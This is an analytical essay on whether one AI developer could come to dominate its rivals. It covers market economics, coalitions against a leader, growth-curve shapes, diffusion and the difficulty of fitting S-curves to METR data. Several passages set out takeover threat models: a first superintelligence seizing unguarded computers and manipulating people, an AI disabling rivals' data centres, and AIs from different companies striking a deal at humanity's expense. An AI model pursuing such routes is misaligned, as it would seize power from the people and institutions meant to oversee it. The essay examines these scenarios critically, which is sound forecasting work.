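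Byrnes estimates that training would be cheap enough for tens of thousands of groups to train the new AI once they knew how. On his account, a lead of weeks could still be decisive, because the first superintelligence would find many unguarded computers to seize, business opportunities to take and people to manipulate before others arrived. Weaker AIs already in use would not have used up these opportunities, because a much more capable system could exploit ones they had missed.

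Nobody has found the method Byrnes expects. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier rarely produce very profitable technologies, though he offers Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as exceptions. His hardware estimate is also doubtful. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections required one byte, the model would take up 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. A more compact method might avoid this, but he would have to show how. He gives no argument for his claim that language models will stall, and METR's chart has shown no stall so far. Since he places the new method perhaps 5 to 25 years away, close competition between today's developers is little evidence against him.

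### Winning without a decisive moment

A large developer might also win by outgrowing the others. It earns more, buys more computing, builds better AI and earns more again. Strategy games such as *Civilization* often follow the same pattern. A player with more land supports more cities, which produce more research and more soldiers to take more land.

This variant of the argument works only if being larger makes a developer grow by a higher percentage. If two developers grow by the same percentage, the ratio between them stays the same, as with the two strains of bacteria above, even though the larger one reinvests more money. But if one developer has 60 percent of the industry's resources and grows by 60 percent a year, while another has 40 percent and grows by 50 percent a year, the larger one has about 74 percent after ten years and 95 percent after forty.

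In human organisations, the benefits of size usually fade as departments pursue their own interests and information gets lost between them. Copies of one AI might share the same aims and exchange information far faster than people can talk, so an organisation of copies could benefit from size for longer. No one has yet run such an organisation on the scale of a large company.

Slow growth also gives the other developers time to combine against the leader, as human players in these games tend to do. Kokotajlo replies that sharing AI research is harder than organising a trade embargo, because progress depends on rare individuals who talk face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would count as one project. He concedes a lot with that second reply, since a coalition of most of the world's developers would be very different from one developer dominating the rest.

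### From capability to power

Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* states that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats this as a premise that needs its own defence, and rough figures from KatjaGrace's discussion show why. There, AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. At ten thousand times, it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He thought others were significantly more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets by force than the company was to start taking theirs without serious repercussions.

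A project might be able to dominate without outproducing the world, by stealing or by stopping its opponents from acting together. One reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered large empires with a few hundred men each. Others objected that disease, hostages and many local allies also helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war. In his later review he imagines a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism. These routes to power are plausible, but they depend on politics at least as much as on technology.

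### What evidence could test

Each of the four premises is a claim about how the world works, since none follows from logic or from the definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write its view as a curve relating investment to results, and to say which past observations would prove it wrong. For self-improvement, this means comparing the effort put into AI research, including the part done by AI, with the resulting progress. The time followers take to match a new model shows whether gains stay inside one project. Researchers can measure both the length of a lead and the speed of improvement, at least roughly, while the race is under way.

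Power over rivals is much harder to test in advance. Experiments can measure how well an AI breaks into computers or persuades people, but no experiment reproduces how governments would respond if they believed they were about to lose control. Byrnes's version is even harder to test, because its main premise is about a method no one has discovered.

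## The case that a few rivals stay close together

A handful of developers could remain at the frontier whether AI growth levels off or compounds. AI is expensive to build and cheap to supply, which leaves room for only a few sellers, but customers can switch between them easily enough to stop one from taking the whole market. Developers who see a rival about to overpower them can also join forces against it.

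### How many developers a market can support

Training a model is a fixed cost, the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Answering one more request adds a marginal cost. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. At the time, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) of output from GPT-4o, which they thought was close to the cost of running the model. A single model can also write code, plan holidays and check documents, so its developer can spread the fixed cost over many kinds of business.

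If these savings never ran out, AI would be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a fixed cost shuts out competitors only if it is large compared with demand. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and running ChatGPT for a year cost about $5 billion, against revenue of more than $10 billion.

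That comparison covers only one finished model. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a hypothetical example that also includes the next one. In it, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion. The model earns a $2 billion profit, but the company loses money because it is already spending $10 billion on the next model. The fixed cost that limits the number of developers is therefore the cost of staying at the frontier.

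Amodei expects the industry to settle into what economists call a Cournot equilibrium. Each firm decides how much to supply, and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. This roughly fits AI, since developers must commit to data centres before they know the demand. In the simplest version, demand follows P = a − bQ, where P is the price and Q the total quantity sold, and every firm has the same running cost c per unit. Each of n firms then earns

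(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

before fixed costs. If M is what a monopolist would earn, this equals 4M / (n + 1)². With M at $100 billion a year, each of two firms earns $44 billion, each of three $25 billion, each of four $16 billion and each of five $11 billion. If staying at the frontier costs $15 billion a year, four firms can survive and a fifth would lose money.

### Similar products and easy switching

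In November 2024 the leading models were close substitutes. Korinek and Vipra compared them using ratings from a site where people judge two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. OpenAI's top-ranked model had a 55 percent chance of beating Google's best and a 58 percent chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. Their first draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), had described OpenAI as the clear leader with GPT-4. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. A single year's ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the market will end up.

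When models are this similar, a customer loses little by changing supplier. Axios reports that corporate IT departments are avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. A company can also use several at once, perhaps one for programming and another for customer service. Individual users switch less readily, because they get used to one product and a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for a second. Korinek and Vipra warn that this reluctance to switch makes a dominant position more stable.

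Social networks tend towards monopoly because each new member makes the network more useful to the others. A ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when somebody else joins, but could gain indirectly if more users supply more training data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market with this feedback loop and looks for the strength at which competition among several firms turns into monopoly. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the loop matters much now, because developers increasingly improve models by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, which depends more on good practice environments than on users.

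They also argue that followers can match a frontier model cheaply about six months later. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a late-2024 model that outperformed GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million to train. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made the cheap training run possible.

Following the leading AI developers costs less the further behind a follower is willing to be. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models grew about 3.1-fold a year, and Goldstein and Salib cite one that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. If both trends hold, matching the frontier of six months ago costs about a third as much as training today's best model, and matching the frontier of a year ago costs about a ninth. These figures suggest a small group at the front and a larger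 one behind it.

Some buyers may have no use for second-tier models. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, an economics essay, argues that defenders against hacking need a model at least as good as the attackers' and will pay heavily for it. According to the essay, this demand could move OpenAI and Anthropic well ahead of all other developers, though followers may catch up if progress slows.

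Similar products can also reduce the number of sellers. If two firms sell identical models and compete on price, each undercuts the other until the price covers only running costs, and neither recovers the cost of training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 was close to it. They note that many digital platforms competed at a loss for years until one or a few were left. For several rivals to last, their models must therefore be similar enough that customers can switch easily but different enough that prices stay above running costs. Amodei thinks this condition holds, because models differ in style and even in the kinds of programming they do well.

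### What the heads of developers expect

Amodei told Patel that AI would have "three, maybe four" players, as cloud computing does, rather than a monopoly. Entering would take something like $100 billion and a great deal of skill, and the added competition would reduce the profits that attracted the newcomer. In the Cournot example, three or four firms survive if staying at the frontier costs between 11 and 25 percent of a monopolist's profit. Nobody knows the real ratio. Amodei also has an interest in the forecast, since he leads one of the likely survivors and raises money from investors who want to hear that competition will leave room for profit.

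Amodei also offered the counter-argument that if AIs learn to build AI models by themselves, the skill that keeps newcomers out could spread to everyone. That would remove barriers across the whole economy, but he expected it to happen long after AI had reached the level of a "country of geniuses". Patel responded that few technologies spread as quickly as improvements in AI methods, which suggests that the industry is naturally open to followers. Amodei answered that parts of AI research are not moving fast, and that once AIs build their successors, the whole economy will move at about the same pace.

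Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has been less definite. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), one of his three endgames has a single company powerful enough to shut out every rival and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. He attached no odds to this possibility, but describing it shows that he doesn't think market forces rule out a single winner.

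Investors' choices are also weak evidence that several developers will stay close together. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, a newsletter essay, notes that the venture firm Sequoia Capital has put money into OpenAI, xAI and several smaller developers. An investor might do this because it expects several winners, or because it expects one and can't tell which.

### When only one firm can pay

In the Cournot example, two firms each earn four-ninths of a monopolist's profit, so the market supports only one firm once the fixed cost exceeds about 44 percent of that profit. Suppose the fixed cost starts at $15 billion and triples every year, while the monopoly profit starts at $100 billion and doubles. The market supports four firms at first, three after one year, two after two years and one after three. If the cost and the profit grow at the same rate, four firms survive indefinitely. Korinek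 and Vipra leave open whether the investment needed or the profits developers expect will grow faster.

However, developers choose how much to spend on training, and they could stop spending more before all but one failed. Amodei argues that they will, because each additional dollar spent on research brings less improvement once a company is spending $50 billion a year. Patel replied that the extra spending is worthwhile if a competitor is doing the same. A developer that holds back may save money but lose its place at the frontier.

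A rival with another source of money can also survive losses that would bankrupt an independent company. *The Warring States Period*, a forum post, admits underestimating how readily investors would finance challengers, and cites Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, whose other businesses can pay for repeated attempts. Governments could do the same for national champions. A second developer may therefore last long after the market alone would have stopped supporting it, but only while its backers are willing to pay.

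### Coalitions against a leader

These economic factors would not stop a developer from using its AI to disable its competitors. The strategic argument is that a leader strong enough to beat any one rival may still be too weak to beat all of them combined. Suppose a leader has 40 percent of the relevant power and three followers have 20 percent each. The leader is twice as strong as any one follower, but the followers together have 60 percent.

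In multiplayer games of *Civilization*, players who ally against the leader often end up in two blocs of nearly equal strength, which fight for the rest of the game. Similarly, in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe, several states were able to govern large territories, but coalitions of other states held them back. AIs that can foresee a rival's growth should form alliances at least as readily. If the benefits of size also diminish at some point, the leader's growth slows and the balance can last. The number of rivals can still fall, and the balance need not be peaceful.

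Kokotajlo's objection, that AI research is hard to share, applies less to a coalition that only wants to contain the leader. Members can refuse to sell chips to the leader, warn each other of attacks and ask governments to intervene without pooling their research.

Another weakness is the assumption that rivals' power adds up. That may be true of factories or soldiers, but it isn't always true of thinking. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong players. If the leader can find a way to attack that its rivals can't recognise, their numbers may not protect them.

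### When a coalition forms too late

Rivals must notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out while they still have more combined power than the leader. In the example above, if the leader grows by 10 percent a month and the others by 5 percent, the rivals have a little under nine months to do this. If the leader doubles every month while the others still grow by 5 percent, they have about 19 days. Developers could perhaps negotiate a pact in nine months, especially with governments pressing them, but they could hardly do so in 19 days.

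Secrecy shortens the time further, because rivals judge one another mainly by released products, and a developer may have a much stronger model that it hasn't released. Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, as the essay on cybersecurity above reports. Anthropic announced what it was doing, but a developer that wanted to dominate the others would have reason to stay quiet.

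Even when all the rivals see the leader as a threat, each would rather leave the resisting to the others, and the leader can offer one of them a separate deal. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. When Prussia fought him the following year, he destroyed most of its army within weeks. Later coalitions did defeat Napoleon, but they had years to learn from such mistakes, as AI developers would in a slow takeoff.

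### Large organisations without human friction

If a leading developer suffered from the internal friction that limits large human organisations, its growth would slow. Game designers can't easily simulate that friction, so they add artificial penalties, such as higher upkeep and unrest, to stop large empires from dominating the game.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a theoretical model of firms made up of people and AIs. For a given mix of members, a firm prefers the size with the highest output per member. In the model, that size depends on how well the members coordinate, not on how competent they are. More competent members alone would therefore not change the size of firms, but AIs that coordinate differently from people could.

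Copies of one AI could pass their internal states to each other directly, at up to terabytes a second, and might avoid most of the friction. That possibility weakens the case for a lasting balance, which relied partly on the leader's growth slowing. AIs in a coalition might also bargain faster than human diplomats, but they would come from different developers, with different goals and perhaps incompatible internal states, and they would still have to check whether their partners were cheating. The leader's copies would need much less checking if training had really given them the same goals.

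### Several companies without several independent AIs

A stable market of three or four companies is weak evidence of a stable balance among their AIs. The companies might build their products on the same underlying model, or train their models on one another's outputs until the models share the same weaknesses. One AI might then influence or break into the others while the companies kept competing for customers. AIs from different companies could also have more in common with each other than with their owners, as the two systems do in *AI 2027* when they make a deal at humanity's expense.

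Much depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If defence is at least as easy, a few well-behaved AIs of similar strength could contain a dangerous one, much as police contain criminals without being stronger than all of them combined. But if one successful cyberattack can disable every rival's data centres, being as strong as the attacker will not protect them.

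## How the shape of growth changes a lead

How a lead changes as AI improves affects how long rivals have to organise against the leader and how strong the leader will be by then. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one always four months behind the other, and a single number measures their capability, so that twice the number means twice the capability. The figures in this example are illustrative.

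The follower is today where the leader was four months ago, so the leader's advantage is whatever it has gained since then. If the leader doubled its capability in that time, it is twice as capable as the follower, and if it gained 10 percent, it is 10 percent ahead. The advantage a four-month lead gives therefore depends on whether growth is exponential, logistic or hyperbolic.

### The same path, four months apart

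Suppose capability grows exponentially, doubling every four months, and the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1. After a year they are at 16 and 8, and after two years at 128 and 64. The leader is always twice as capable, but the absolute gap has grown from 1 to 64. On a chart with a linear axis the two lines spread apart, while on a logarithmic axis they stay parallel.

Whether the growing gap matters depends on what the numbers represent. If they are billions of dollars, a leader that matches everything its rival spends has $1 billion left over at the start and $64 billion two years later. If they are the strengths of two chess programs on a scale where only the ratio affects the odds of winning, the leader's odds are the same after two years as at the start.

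On an S-curve with the same early growth rate, the ratio also begins near 2. The follower passes its inflection point four months after the leader. Midway between those dates, the absolute gap is widest, with the leader at 59 percent of the ceiling and the follower at 41 percent, a ratio of about 1.41. A year after the leader's inflection point, they are at 89 and 80 percent, a ratio of about 1.11, and after another year the ratio is below 1.02. The follower is still four months behind, but the leader now gains almost nothing in four months.

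Hyperbolic growth has the opposite effect. If the leader's capability is C / (T − t), the follower is on the same curve with its date of infinity four months later, and the ratio between them is

(T − t + 4) / (T − t) = 1 + 4 / (T − t),

with time in months. Forty months before T the leader is only 1.1 times as capable. Four months before T it is twice as capable, one month before T five times, and one week before T about eighteen times. Early on, this race looks closer than the exponential one, so the fact that two developers are close today doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth.

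No real quantity reaches infinity, so a lead also depends on what happens when growth stops. Suppose both developers face a ceiling at the level the leader reaches one month before T. The leader stops there with five times the follower's capability. The follower keeps growing, and the ratio falls to 4 after one month, 3 after two, 2 after three and 1 after four. The leader's advantage therefore disappears within four months unless the leader uses it.

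Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to national economies, whose relative sizes stay constant if they all grow at the same exponential rate. The essay expects this to change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do both the mental and the physical work people do. A country could then spend its output on more AI labour, which would produce more output. It models each economy as

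Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is the same for every country. This is the hyperbolic formula again, with T equal to 1 / (k · Y₀). An economy that starts twice as large reaches T in half the time, so a head start in size is equivalent to a head start in time.

Such growth is far from certain. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says it is plausible that better software alone could make AI progress faster and faster, even with a fixed stock of hardware.

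Economies that trade freely with each other should count as one economy in the formula. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the rest of the world traded freely among itself, it would be three times as large and would reach T in a third of the time. A country could therefore outgrow everyone else combined only if it began with more than half of world output. Developers that pooled their research and computing would likewise count as one larger developer, so followers have a reason to combine early under hyperbolic growth.

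The essay also considers what happens after growth ends. A country that led the world because of its technology would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and other countries would catch up. But if it had meanwhile taken control of most of the solar energy available in space, it would stay ahead after losing its technical lead.

### Developers that grow at different rates

Two developers rarely have equal staff, computing and data, so they will probably grow at different rates. Suppose they start with equal capability, but one doubles its capability every 4 months and the other every 4.4 months. After 44 months, the faster one has doubled eleven times and the slower one ten times, so the faster one is twice as capable. It is four times as capable after 88 months and eight times as capable after 132 months. The slower developer also falls further behind in time. It is 4.4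 months behind after 44 months and 8.8 months behind after 88.

A modest difference in growth rates is enough if it lasts, as in the earlier example of a large developer that outgrows a smaller one. But eleven years is a long time in AI, and the faster developer could lose its advantage when staff leave or a rival finds a better method.

By the same arithmetic, if the developer that starts twice as capable has the longer doubling time, the follower catches up after 44 months and then pulls ahead.

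### What diffusion does to the gap

The analysis so far leaves out what the developers learn from each other. In practice, followers hire the leader's staff, read its papers and study its products, and a follower that is further behind has more to copy. A simple model makes the follower's extra growth proportional to the log gap, g, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. The log gap is 0 when the developers are equal and about 0.69 when the leader is twice as capable.

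Suppose the leader grows by 0.19 a month and the follower's own research would give it 0.17 a month. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 3.6 and 4.1 months. If the follower also gains 0.1 · g a month by copying, the log gap changes at the rate

dg/dt = 0.19 − 0.17 − 0.1 · g = 0.02 − 0.1 · g.

The two effects cancel when g is 0.2, a ratio of about 1.22. If the leader starts twice as capable, the ratio falls to about 1.42 after a year and 1.28 after two. If the developers start level, the ratio rises towards 1.22. Near that ratio, the follower stays about one month behind. It doesn't overtake the leader, because it has less to copy as the gap narrows.

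Without diffusion, developers that started level would differ by a factor of two after about three years, and the ratio would keep growing. With diffusion, the natural log of the ratio settles at the difference in growth rates divided by the catch-up rate. If the catch-up rate is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the ratio settles at about 1.5, and if it is 0.01, at about 7.4. Slow diffusion can therefore stop the ratio from growing indefinitely and still leave the leader far ahead.

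The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses equations of this form for a leading and a following economy. In one example, the catch-up rate is 0.14 a year, which halves the log gap in about five years. The rate of 0.1 a month used above halves it in seven months. If developers caught up as slowly as in Sytsma's example and their own growth rates still differed by 0.02 a month, the ratio would settle at about 5.6.

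Sytsma treats the leader's independent growth advantage as temporary. Once it ends, diffusion closes the gap completely, unless being ahead makes the leader grow faster. If that effect outweighs diffusion, the coefficient on g becomes positive and the lead widens. With a coefficient of +0.1 a month, a ratio of 2 becomes 4 after seven months, 16 after fourteen and 256 after twenty-one.

A lead can also sustain itself indirectly, when two gaps that might each close alone keep each other open. Sytsma tracks a gap in AI quality and a gap in deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses AI. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. When hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, both gaps close only if the product of their catch-up rates exceeds the product of their effects on each other.

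For example, suppose both catch-up rates are 0.1 a month, so their product is 0.01. If each gap adds to the other at a rate of 0.05, the product of those two rates is 0.0025, which is smaller than 0.01, and the gaps close. If each adds at a rate of 0.15, the product is 0.0225, which is larger, and the gaps widen. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion would be sufficient for lasting economic dominance but is not necessary for it. The model keeps these rates constant, but Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever.

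The catch-up rate therefore strongly affects the outcome, and it could change as AI improves. Forethought considers diffusion the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing spent on each answer. That alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of any model sold online. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. A single company can more easily refuse such sales because it can coordinate its decisions better than a country can.

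Diffusion may weaken once AIs do most of the research. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that leaks and spying would then fall sharply, because no human employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could take a job among AIs in a data centre. This is a good reason to expect fewer stolen secrets, but rivals could still copy any product on sale. If a leader could also afford to keep its best systems off the market, the catch-up rate might fall just as the leader's growth sped up.

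### Fitting enough doublings into a lead

Bostrom's comparison of the lead with the doubling time, described earlier, implies that when developers follow the same path, the leader is far more capable only if the doubling time is much shorter than the lead. With a four-month lead, capability must double about every five weeks for the leader to be ten times as capable, and every twelve days for it to be a thousand times as capable.

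This is difficult because each training run takes months. If a model takes four months to train, the leader is only one model ahead, and that one model would have to provide the whole tenfold gain. An AI that invents better training methods in an afternoon doesn't remove this delay, since someone still has to train the next model.

Some improvements don't require a full training run. A developer can quickly change the software around a model, such as the tools it uses or the way it divides up a task. A future AI might also learn new skills as it works, as people do. These shorter cycles could satisfy the condition, but only if the gains don't run out after a few rounds.

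Forethought considers a company that has to expand in the physical world. Suppose the company has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines. It has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion.

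The essay estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI arrived. At that rate, the company would have less than $1.7 trillion after nine months. Its author later judged faster doubling more plausible if AI software had first improved very rapidly, because much better AI could design machines that reproduce more quickly. Even then, the company would need its monopoly to last and governments not to intervene. The essay describes this outcome as possible but unlikely.

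### Why a lead in months is easier to interpret

The ratios in these examples are meaningful only because the examples assumed that one developer could be "twice as capable" as another. Real capability scales don't justify that assumption. Suppose the leader scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the follower scores 145, a ratio of 1.03. The index has an arbitrary zero, so Epoch AI could subtract 140 from every score without losing any information. The scores would then be 10 and 5, a ratio of 2. By the rough conversion given earlier, five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the leader could complete tasks twice as long.

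Changing the scale does not affect a lead measured in months, as long as the new scale keeps the models in the same order. If the follower takes four months to reach the leader's present score on one scale, it also takes four months on the other.

The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale, as the comparison of METR's and Epoch AI's charts showed. The claim that "capability" grows hyperbolically therefore has no definite consequence for a race until someone specifies a quantity with real units, such as research output or money. We can predict how quickly two developers will improve from the ratio of their research output, but not from the ratio of their index scores.

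Measuring a lead in months also has limits. The result depends on which abilities the test covers, since a follower could match the leader in programming but be six months behind in hacking. Observers can measure the lead with certainty only after the follower has caught up. The number of months also doesn't show how much the leader could do in the meantime.

In a comment on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reader asked whether a developer's ability to dominate should depend on its lead in ideas rather than its lead in time. The author thought this might be a better model. He hoped someone would find historical data showing whether the lead needed for dominance, measured in years, had shrunk as the pace of discovery rose.

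### A threshold the leader can use

Exponential growth alone does not produce a single winner, since two developers can double every four months for decades and keep the same ratio. One of them can win if growth becomes faster than exponential, if it keeps growing at a higher rate and diffusion is too weak to offset the difference, or if it reaches a usable threshold first. A usable threshold is a level of capability that lets the leader stop its rivals before they reach it, such as the score of 55 in the earlier S-curve example.

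The effect of a lead depends on whether the threshold is a fixed level of capability or a ratio between developers. Suppose a developer can disable its rivals' data centres once its AI reaches a capability of 1,000, whatever the rivals' own level. On the same exponential path, the leader reaches 1,000 while the follower is at 500, and has four months to act before the follower reaches 1,000 too. But suppose the rivals use their AIs for defence, and an attack succeeds only if the attacker is five times as capable as the defender. The exponential leader never reaches that ratio, because its ratio stays at 2. The leader on the S-curve doesn't either, since its ratio starts near 2 and falls. The hyperbolic leader reaches a ratio of 5 one month before T, provided growth lasts that long.

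The leader must also have time to finish what it starts. A cyberattack might take days, which fits into four months. Winning elections or buying up the world's chip supply would probably take years, and a follower on the same path would pass the same threshold in that time.

In KatjaGrace's discussion, the reader diegocaleiro suggested that controlling a well-chosen part of the world economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Paul Christiano described another route, in which the value of resources changes suddenly. If AI research went from a small part of the economy to the most valuable thing in it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thought this was not very likely, and that the change would have to be both fast and unexpected, because otherwise others would buy those resources first.

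Another reader, Liso, doubted that a decisive advantage has to be fast or surprising. A grandmaster who played a much stronger chess program at one move a year would see defeat coming for decades and still lose. The comparison works for a contest between two players with fixed rules, but governments that saw a developer slowly winning could change the laws it operates under or take away some of its resources.

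## Telling an S-curve from an exponential before it bends

While the leading AI developer is still well ahead, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. This makes the race hard to predict, because the leader's advantage lasts if growth is exponential but fades if it follows an S-curve.

### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Let E be the value on the exponential curve and K the ceiling. The logistic curve with the same early growth is

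x = E / (1 + E/K).

An S-curve is about 1 percent below the matching exponential when the exponential is at 1 percent of the ceiling, and 9 percent below when it is at 10 percent. At the inflection point, the exponential equals the ceiling and the shortfall is 50 percent. If the exponential doubles every four months, the shortfall a year before the inflection point is only 11 percent.

Even at the inflection point, the exponential is only twice as high as the S-curve, and METR can't measure a difference that small from one model's score. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a confidence interval whose upper end is 2.3 times the estimate. That version of the test has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, about twice as many as before, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Combining many models'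 scores helps less than it might, because METR gives them all the same tasks, so an error in a task's length affects every score. A year after the inflection point, the exponential is nine times as high as the S-curve, which is a much easier difference to detect.

Better measurements would not fully solve the problem. Three exact measurements would determine a logistic curve, but Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that a real process may level off without being logistic. Their example is growth that stays exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows. Below 50, such a curve with a ceiling of 100 is identical to one with a ceiling of 1,000, so even perfect measurements taken there could not distinguish them.

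This can happen whenever growth and the later slowdown have separate causes. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an earlier blog post, uses the spread of new products as an example. The first buyers are enthusiasts. If other people behave differently, early sales give no information about how many of those people will eventually buy.

### Why forecasts tend to bend too soon

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve as each batch of cases came in. Before the real inflection point, the fits kept placing it close to the date of the forecast. A chance dip in the latest figures looks just like the start of a bend.

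Published forecasts have been wrong in similar ways. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production continued to rise. A July 2020 paper predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect a total of 14.12 million people. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote a year later, there had been at least ten times that many cases.

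In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) reports the same bias after fitting, by his count, at least 15,000 S-curves. Whatever program he used, the fitted curve tended to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allowed. He compensated by making several fits with different weights and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low ten years later, although he considers this within the expected error.

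*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) used some 35,000 fits to simulated data to work out how much error to expect in an S-curve's estimated ceiling. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling is off by less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. The first half of the curve ends at the inflection point, so forecasters can't use this rule to get a warning before then. METR's scores are also much less accurate than the rule requires.

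Even at the inflection point, it may be too early to fit an S-curve reliably. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated noisy points from a known S-curve and refitted the curve as more points became available. The fit was still wrong with more than 40 points, in the middle stretch where growth is nearly linear. It matched the true curve only once the points began to level off.

### Several S-curves in a row

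Even a correctly estimated ceiling may apply to only one method. Sood and Tellis, who study innovation and marketing, describe how gas-discharge lighting stopped improving and fell behind a competing technology, arc discharge. After almost twenty years, gas discharge improved substantially and retook the lead. An S-curve fitted during those years would have shown a convincing plateau.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues compared models of technological progress on 25 technologies in six markets. Their "Step and Wait" model, which assumes that performance stays flat for a while and then jumps, predicted progress better than traditional smooth curves, including two S-shaped ones. Moore's law, the regular doubling seen in computer chips, didn't hold across markets. Technologies with long waits continued to improve in large steps, so a long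 pause is weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit.

A series of S-curves can also add up to something close to exponential growth. Suppose a new AI method arrives every two years, and each one multiplies the time horizon by 64 before it levels off. That is six doublings in two years, so the horizon doubles every four months on average, even though each method has a ceiling. If each method instead added the same number of hours, the long-run trend would be a straight line. Whether the trend continues depends on how often new methods arrive and how much each contributes, and neither can be inferred from the current method's curve.

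### An S-curve fitted to METR's chart

METR once fitted an S-curve to its time horizons and found an inflection point far in the future. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, disputed that result in February 2026 in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. They used the 15 models METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. The paper gives no units, but the figures make sense only in squared minutes, which makes the typical error about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

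Fitting a curve by squaring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the last few models, which also have the largest uncertainties in minutes. GPT-4 is at 4 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* reports that METR at first put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. A curve that is 20 percent too low for both misses GPT-4 by 0.8 minutes and GPT-5 by about 27. After squaring, the error on GPT-5 counts almost 1,200 times as much.

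METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 20 percent error counts the same for every model. A line fitted this way will usually have a larger squared error in minutes than a curve chosen to minimise that error, whatever the true shape of growth. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also tested each curve on the same AI models used to fit it, which favours curves with more adjustable parameters.

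### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues offer a second model with a more interesting explanation. They divide an AI's ability into a base part, which comes from training on more and better data, and a reasoning part, which comes from the further training behind reasoning models. The time horizon is

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants and each part follows its own S-curve over time. For models that don't reason, the second term in the brackets is zero. The fit puts the inflection point of the base part at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning part at 6 June 2026. On this account, the base models were already slowing when reasoning arrived and kept the overall trend going.

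This explanation is plausible but hard to test with the data. Nearly all the listed models from after November 2024 are reasoning models, so their scores combine gains from the base model with gains from reasoning. Slower gains from the base model and faster gains from reasoning would produce much the same scores as the reverse.

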